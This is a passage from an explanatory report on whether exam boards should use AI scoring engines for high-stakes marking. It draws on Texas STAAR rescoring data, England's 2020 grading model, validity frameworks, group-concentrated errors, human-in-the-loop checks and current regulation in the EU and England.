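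State officials reply that the corrections are a tiny part of the total. In 2026 fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), and more than 3.2 million students took those tests. The 0.5% figure is a fair measure of how much rescoring changed the state's results, but it isn't an error rate. It counts every unreviewed answer as correct, and there was only about one request for every 50 students. The 21% isn't an error rate either, since districts picked the tests whose scores were most likely to go up.

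Appeals matter to the students who win them. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up. Seven students went from failing the English exam to passing, and some no longer had to take a remedial class. But whether a wrong score gets corrected depends partly on money. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, about a quarter of the state's total, and 35% went up. At $50 for each test whose score did not go up, the bill would be about $176,000. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most families have low incomes, doubted that parents would risk $50 themselves.

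The timing of corrections also matters. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reported that high school scores from spring 2026 stayed preliminary until July so that districts could ask for rescoring. For the December 2025 exams, the Texas Education Agency (2026) gave districts two weeks. Later corrections still went into subsequent updates, but not into the reports that the state uses to rate schools.

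### Rescoring that nobody has to request

The state can also review answers itself. In September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students gained credit after experts rechecked answers in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that this was part of an annual review and that the scoring engine had marked none of these answers. The review is separate from the appeals and raised scores for about twice as many students as the appeals did. It covered more than 1.6 million exams, whether or not anyone had complained.

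Texas now automatically has a person re-mark a student's essay when the student's total score is within one point of the next performance level. The state started doing this in December 2025, as the Texas Education Agency announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, although House Bill 8 requires people to re-mark certain reading and writing tests only from the 2027–28 school year. Districts receive a report with the original and new essay scores, each from 0 to 10, according to the agency's *Additional STAAR Reports*.

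This puts human time where a small error is most likely to change a result, and no one has to know the rules or pay $50. It should also provide fairer evidence about the engine than appeals do, because essays are selected for re-marking by the student's total, not by districts. The evidence would still be slightly skewed. Some students are just below a boundary only because their essay got an unluckily low score, so we should expect more scores to rise than fall.

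Automatic rescoring mostly helps students just below a boundary. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short of passing and 1,000 are exactly on the pass mark. If a second marker raises the essay scores of one in six of the first group, about 170 more students pass. A second marker might also have lowered the scores of one in six of the second group, but no one re-marks their essays, so they keep their pass. The pass rate will rise a little even if students write no better, and anyone comparing 2026 with 2025 has to allow for that. Raise Your Hand Texas' *Across the Lawn* (2025), a newsletter from an education advocacy group, described the bill as covering any case where a one-point change would affect the level, which, read literally, would include students just above a boundary too.

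The rule also misses the largest errors. Suppose the pass mark is 30 and a student should have a total of 32, but the engine gives a 0 to an essay that deserved a 6. The student's total is then 26, which is too far below the pass mark for automatic rescoring. If the error were only 3 points, the total would be 29 and a person would re-mark the essay. The 6-point error stands unless the essay happens to be in a sample, the engine had low confidence in the score, or someone at the school notices and asks.

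## Deciding whether a high-stakes use is acceptable

Some wrong scores will get past every check, and human markers give wrong scores too. An exam board that wants to use a scoring engine has to decide which errors it can accept, what evidence it needs, and what alternative to compare the engine with.

### Validity

Testing specialists call a use of a score valid when there is good evidence for the conclusions people draw from it. Williamson quotes the US professional standards to this effect in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, published in January 2026. Validity in this sense is judged for each use of a score rather than for the test as a whole. An essay score may be good evidence that a student needs help with paragraphs, weaker evidence that the student will cope with a history degree, and hardly any evidence of how well the school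 teaches history.

For school exams, Williamson presents a chain of claims that all need support. The questions get students to show the intended skill, the marks reflect the quality of the work, the questions cover enough of the syllabus, and the result indicates wider competence and likely success in later study or work. A scoring engine directly affects the claim about marks, but it can also weaken the others. If students learn that it rewards long answers and spend their lessons practising padding, the exam no longer gets them to show the intended skill.

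A board also has to be clear about what it claims for the engine. Williamson lists four possibilities, taken from an earlier framework:

- **Prediction:** the engine gives the score a human marker would have given, by whatever means.
- **Complement:** it judges some aspects of writing better than people do and others worse.
- **Replication:** it does what human markers do, including their mistakes.
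- **Improvement:** it keeps the strengths of human marking and removes the faults.

Agreement with human markers, however high, supports only the claim that an engine can predict their scores. The toy engine that scored essays by length agreed perfectly with its markers, but once students wrote short essays, a university could not have learned from its scores which students can argue. Stress tests, results for separate groups and comparisons with other measures of the same skill can support the stronger claims.

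An engine's marks still need to generally agree with those of trained markers, because there is little other evidence that it can judge writing. But the quality of the human marks limits how strong this evidence can be, since an engine that matches them also reproduces their faults.

### Spread and concentrated errors

Suppose 100,000 candidates take an exam marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Of these, 2,000 deserve each mark from 40 to 59, and a total of 10,000 deserve 80 or above. In each row of the table, the marks awarded are wrong by an average of one mark per candidate.

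| Who gets a wrong mark | Size of the error | Wrongly fail | Wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1 mark, up or down at random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One group of 10,000, with the same range of marks as everyone else | 10 marks too low | 2,000 | 0 |
| The 20,000 who deserve 50 to 59 | 5 marks too low | 10,000 | 0 |
| The 10,000 who deserve 80 or more | 10 marks too low | 0 | 0 |

Errors just above the pass mark damage pass rates by far the most. Errors at the top of the mark range don't change who passes, but they could cause strong candidates to lose their university places.

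Random errors and errors in one group both produce 2,000 wrong results, but they affect candidates very differently. With random errors, one candidate in 50 gets the wrong result, and all of these candidates were within a mark of the boundary. When the errors fall on one group, one in five of its members wrongly fails, including people whose work deserved a 59.

Random errors also tend to cancel out. If the exam has four papers with independent errors of one mark, the typical error in a candidate's total is two marks, whereas candidates in a group that loses ten marks on every paper each lose 40. Resits help with random errors too. If the pass mark is 50, a candidate who deserves exactly 50 has an even chance of passing each time and only a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. A member of the group who deserves 55 gets 45 every time, and so fails however many times they resit.

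Human markers also have consistent faults, but each marker's faults affect fewer people. In Schools Week's *Ofqual: We won't let robot markers take over*, Jo Saxton, then the head of Ofqual, said that 70,000 markers had dealt with 15 million exam scripts that year. That is about 214 scripts each on average, whereas one engine could apply the same mistake to every script in a subject.

If the board didn't foresee a failure, it can't send the affected essays to human markers, because it doesn't know which essays they are. The affected candidates may share only a habit that is hard to notice, such as opening with a quotation.

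These failures are also hard to explain on appeal. A human marker can reread the essay and defend or correct the mark. A language model can write a justification too, but Williamson warns that it may not describe how the model arrived at the mark. It is also difficult to show that a neural network's mark took account of the whole answer, as Ofqual's rules require.

If the board can work out why one essay got the wrong mark, it can re-mark just the others with the same feature. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark everything if the board can't explain the error. In the invented exam, at five minutes an essay, re-marking only the essays with that feature would take about 830 hours, and re-marking all of them would take about 8,300.

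### England's 2020 grades

After the government cancelled England's exams in 2020, schools sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Teachers' grades were more generous on average than past exam results, which was a reason to adjust them. For most A-level classes (A-levels are the exams students take at 18), Ofqual's model used the school's results from earlier years, adjusted for how well its current students had done in previous exams, to calculate how many of each grade the school should get. It then assigned those grades in order of the teachers' ranking. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades.

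About four in ten of the A-level grades produced by Ofqual's model were lower than those teachers had submitted, and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades within a week. *Education AI based assessment systems* (APPG AI, 2020), a parliamentary group's briefing, called the model flawed.

A simplified version shows how such a model can get the national share of top grades right and still give a student the wrong grade. Suppose 1,000 schools each enter 20 students a year for a subject, and every student has a 2% chance of deserving the top grade. The chance that a school has had no top grades in three years is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%, so this is true of about 300 schools. The chance that at least one of a school's 20 students this year deserves a top grade is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. So in about 100 of those 300 schools, at least one student deserves a top grade but can't get one because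 the school has no record of them. Other schools get more top grades than they should, so the national share can still be exactly 2%.

The model had some validity for keeping national results steady from year to year, but that was not evidence that a particular student deserved a B, because there were no exam answers from the student for it to use. This weakness was foreseeable from the design, so 2020 is not an example of unpredictable failure. A board can still make the same mistake with a scoring engine if it treats a good national average as evidence that each student's score is right.

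Williamson also notes that students in England expect experts to judge their work, and that changing this can provoke a strong reaction, as it did during the pandemic. Even an accurate marking engine could lose candidates' trust if they don't understand how it arrives at their marks or who is responsible for them.

### Unreliable, unexplained and biased

In *The future of standardised assessment*, Cesare Aloisi (2023) argues that unreliability, low explainability and bias remain unsolved problems in even the best AI systems. Each would weaken the conclusions people can draw from national exam results, and this loss of validity would reduce trust in the exams. Aloisi was head of research and development at AQA, one of England's largest exam boards, when Fischer (2023) used the board as a teaching case on AI marking in *Evaluating the ethics of machines assessing humans*.

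Aloisi uses a model in which trust depends on ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. The validity evidence that an exam board collects supports all four. Aloisi thinks solving the three problems should put AI-assisted exams on a par with traditional ones. But this might not fully reassure the public, so boards would also have to change how they check quality.

Unfamiliar data matter most for predictability. Williamson notes that exam boards in England rarely reuse questions or trial them, so a board has no answers to a new question until students have sat the exam. An English language test sets the same kinds of task repeatedly, often to similar candidates, so evidence about an engine can build up over the years. Aloisi's objection is therefore stronger for A-level history than for a language test, although a language test's candidates can change when a government changes its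 visa rules. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* accepts that a test provider must understand how an engine affects validity before introducing it.

Human markers are also unreliable and sometimes biased, and they can't fully explain their judgements, so the three problems don't by themselves show that human marking is better. Only measurements from the exam concerned can show whether an engine is worse on any of these counts. Progress since 2023 may have reduced the problems, but it hasn't removed them. In 2026, OpRaise's models still gave the best essays far too few marks.

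### Human markers are inconsistent too

Testing agencies and states that use scoring engines reply that human marking is inconsistent, slow and expensive. Texas needed thousands fewer temporary scorers after it introduced its engine. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes the industry's case that human markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exams already have double marking, moderation and statistical checks. The association thinks AI should be judged by whether it can make that whole process more accurate, consistent and fair, not by whether it is perfect.

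As evidence, the association describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated human marks more than 91% of the time on tens of thousands of answers, and people reviewed the low-confidence ones. That is encouraging, but the association gives no results by group and no details about the answers on which the marks disagreed.

The association is right to compare whole processes, but the comparison can have an awkward result. Suppose a board has one person mark each essay, which wrongly fails 3,000 of 100,000 candidates, and an engine would wrongly fail only 2,000.

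| | Group of 10,000 | Other 90,000 | Total wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human marker | 300 (3%) | 2,700 (3%) | 3,000 |
| Engine alone | 800 (8%) | 1,200 (1.3%) | 2,000 |
| People mark the group, engine marks the rest | 300 (3%) | 1,200 (1.3%) | 1,500 |

The engine alone makes a third fewer mistakes but more than doubles the risk for one candidate in ten. Dividing the work between people and the engine is better than either alone, provided the board can recognise the group's essays in advance, as it can if they are all lab reports. If nobody has discovered what these essays have in common, the board can choose only between the first two rows, and it will probably think the engine is better for everyone because it has seen only the totals.

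A similar dispute concerns explanations. Zerilli and colleagues, as reported by Williamson, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, since human decisions are about as opaque. Maclure replies that this compares a machine with a single mind, whereas important human decisions are made within institutions designed to catch individual errors and biases. In an exam, the safeguards include marker training, trial scripts, senior examiners and appeals.

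Maclure's reply is convincing, but it also rules out comparing an engine alone with an ideal pair of careful markers. If the real alternative is one tired marker with a hundred scripts left, the board should measure how well that marker does. If the engine would be used with random double-marking, routing and appeals, the comparison should include them too.

How much marking an engine saves depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a board needs 400 essays from each of five groups, each marked by two people, to check the engine on a new exam. Those 4,000 human readings are 4% of the work of marking every essay once if there are 100,000 candidates, but with 2,000 candidates they are twice the work of marking every essay once, so the engine saves nothing. Williamson warns that if boards stop employing teachers as examiners, there may later be too few people with the expertise to take over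 when an engine fails.

### The machine as second marker

Some people accept AI marking only alongside a human marker. Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI as the sole marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates, but it sees a role for AI in complementing and checking human marking. Ofqual's chief regulator, writing in Tes about Williamson's research, called AI promising for checking marks and training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". Some testing specialists agree, at least about general-purpose models. Williamson cites ETS researchers who concluded in 2024 that the evidence for GPT-4's essay scores was too weak to report them unless they were combined with human scores or scores from ETS's older engine.

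The main advantage is that an unforeseen failure conflicts with a human mark, but this works only if the human marker reaches a judgement independently. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. Researchers told some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, leaving their marks 22% further from the right one than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too high, the supposed source made no difference.

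This is a single experiment on marking one piece of work, but it suggests that asking a teacher to approve an AI's mark may protect students least when the mark is unfairly low. Having the person and the AI mark separately avoids this problem. Williamson points out that reviewing every AI mark properly saves no time, so a board that expects large savings is probably assuming that reviews will be quick.

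Even an engine that only flags disagreements with a human marker can treat groups unequally. Suppose it marks one group a point too low, and a second person rereads any essay on which the engine and the first marker differ by two points or more. If the first marker gives someone in the group one point too many, the gap is two points and the essay is reread, whereas any other candidate would keep the extra point. If the first marker gives them two points too few, the gap is only one point and nobody checks, whereas another candidate's essay would be reread and the mark could be corrected. The group's generous marks are therefore more likely to be reread than its harsh ones, even though people decide every mark. A board can detect this by counting the flags for each group and rereading a random sample of essays that the engine didn't flag.

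The effect of this arrangement depends on how many people now mark each essay. If two do, replacing one with an engine roughly halves the human work but loses a reader who might have noticed something the engine can't detect. If only one does, adding an engine costs more but provides a new check.

### Rules at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what students have learned or decide who gets a place. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitably representative data, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement includes education. Lewis Silkin's *The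 Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU published the law on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect on 27 July. A board that buys an engine before 2 December 2027 can't assume that the supplier already meets the requirements.

Some uses of AI as a check may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that reviews a teacher's grades afterwards and flags departures from the teacher's usual pattern.

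In England, Ofqual has banned AI as the sole marker since September 2023, partly because the rules require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that the ban includes work marked by schools and colleges. Ofqual also cites the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026, but its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, described the regulatory approach as unchanged. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some other countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements would allow, though RM sells marking software and so has an interest.

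University degrees come under different rules. The body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales can examine the facts of how a mark came about, but it can't overturn a mark that is a matter of academic judgement. Wonkhe explains that this means a judgement that needs an academic expert's opinion. It argues that a university whose staff merely approve AI marks may lose this protection, because a student could ask whether an expert ever judged the work. This reading is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it in a case where AI was officially part of the marking.

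In the United States, the main guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014. It is not a law. The Center for Assessment's *Ready or Not* argues that updating such standards about once a decade is probably too slow for AI. Members of an NCME group on AI were still working towards guidelines on its ethical use when they wrote *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Testing companies also write their own guidelines. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025) sets out principles for ETS that include defining the population a system will serve, collecting enough data from each group and updating the data as students change. International guidelines that Williamson summarises add that a programme should have a plan for handling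 errors before it starts. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify how much error is too much, so the board has to set that limit itself.

### Choosing whether and how to use an engine

A board can work through the decision in this order:

1. **Write down the use.** Record which scores the engine will give, what will depend on them, and who is responsible for each mark. Check the law at the same time. If it requires a human marker, the engine can at most be a check.
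2. **Measure the present marking.** Have independent markers reread several hundred essays, and estimate how often candidates get the wrong result under the current system. Include extra essays from near the pass mark and from each important group.
3. **Test the engine on the same terms.** Use answers to the new questions from the candidates who will sit the exam, and include any screening and routing. If nobody can mark enough of these before results come out, the engine shouldn't decide anyone's score.
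4. **Find where the engine does worse than people.** Look at groups, types of answer and the marks around each boundary. If the board can recognise those answers beforehand, people can mark them.
5. **Imagine a fault that nobody has thought of.** Work out how the board would notice it, and whether it could correct the scores before anyone lost a place or a visa.
6. **Keep a way back.** Make sure enough trained markers are available to take over if the engine fails during the exam.

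The fifth step is often decisive because double-marking can miss a rare fault, as it apparently did in Massachusetts. Suppose a fault in the engine takes ten marks off one candidate in 100 in the invented exam. A random sample of 400 essays would contain about four affected essays, and unless somebody looked closely at those four, about 200 people would wrongly fail. If human marks counted and the engine only flagged disagreements, the fault could not directly cause any of those people to fail.

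| Decision | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|
| Allow the engine to mark alone | It does at least as well as the present marking at every boundary and for every group tested, and the board can find and correct an unforeseen fault before it does lasting harm. Practice essays qualify much more easily than final exams. |
| Allow it with routing | It does worse only on answers that the board can recognise, people mark those, and they also mark a random sample of the rest. |
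| Use it only as a check | It does well on average, but there is too little evidence about new questions or some groups, or an unforeseen fault would be too hard to correct in time. |
| Refuse | There is no relevant evidence, the law forbids the use, candidates have no effective appeal, or the checks would cost more than the engine is worth. |

A board may reach different decisions for different parts of the same exam. It could let an engine mark one-point sentence corrections with routing, use the engine as a check on persuasive essays, and not use it for stories, which the board has never set before.

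Whatever the board decides, it should also write down what would lead it to reconsider, such as a new rubric, a retrained engine, a new country or a rise in successful appeals.
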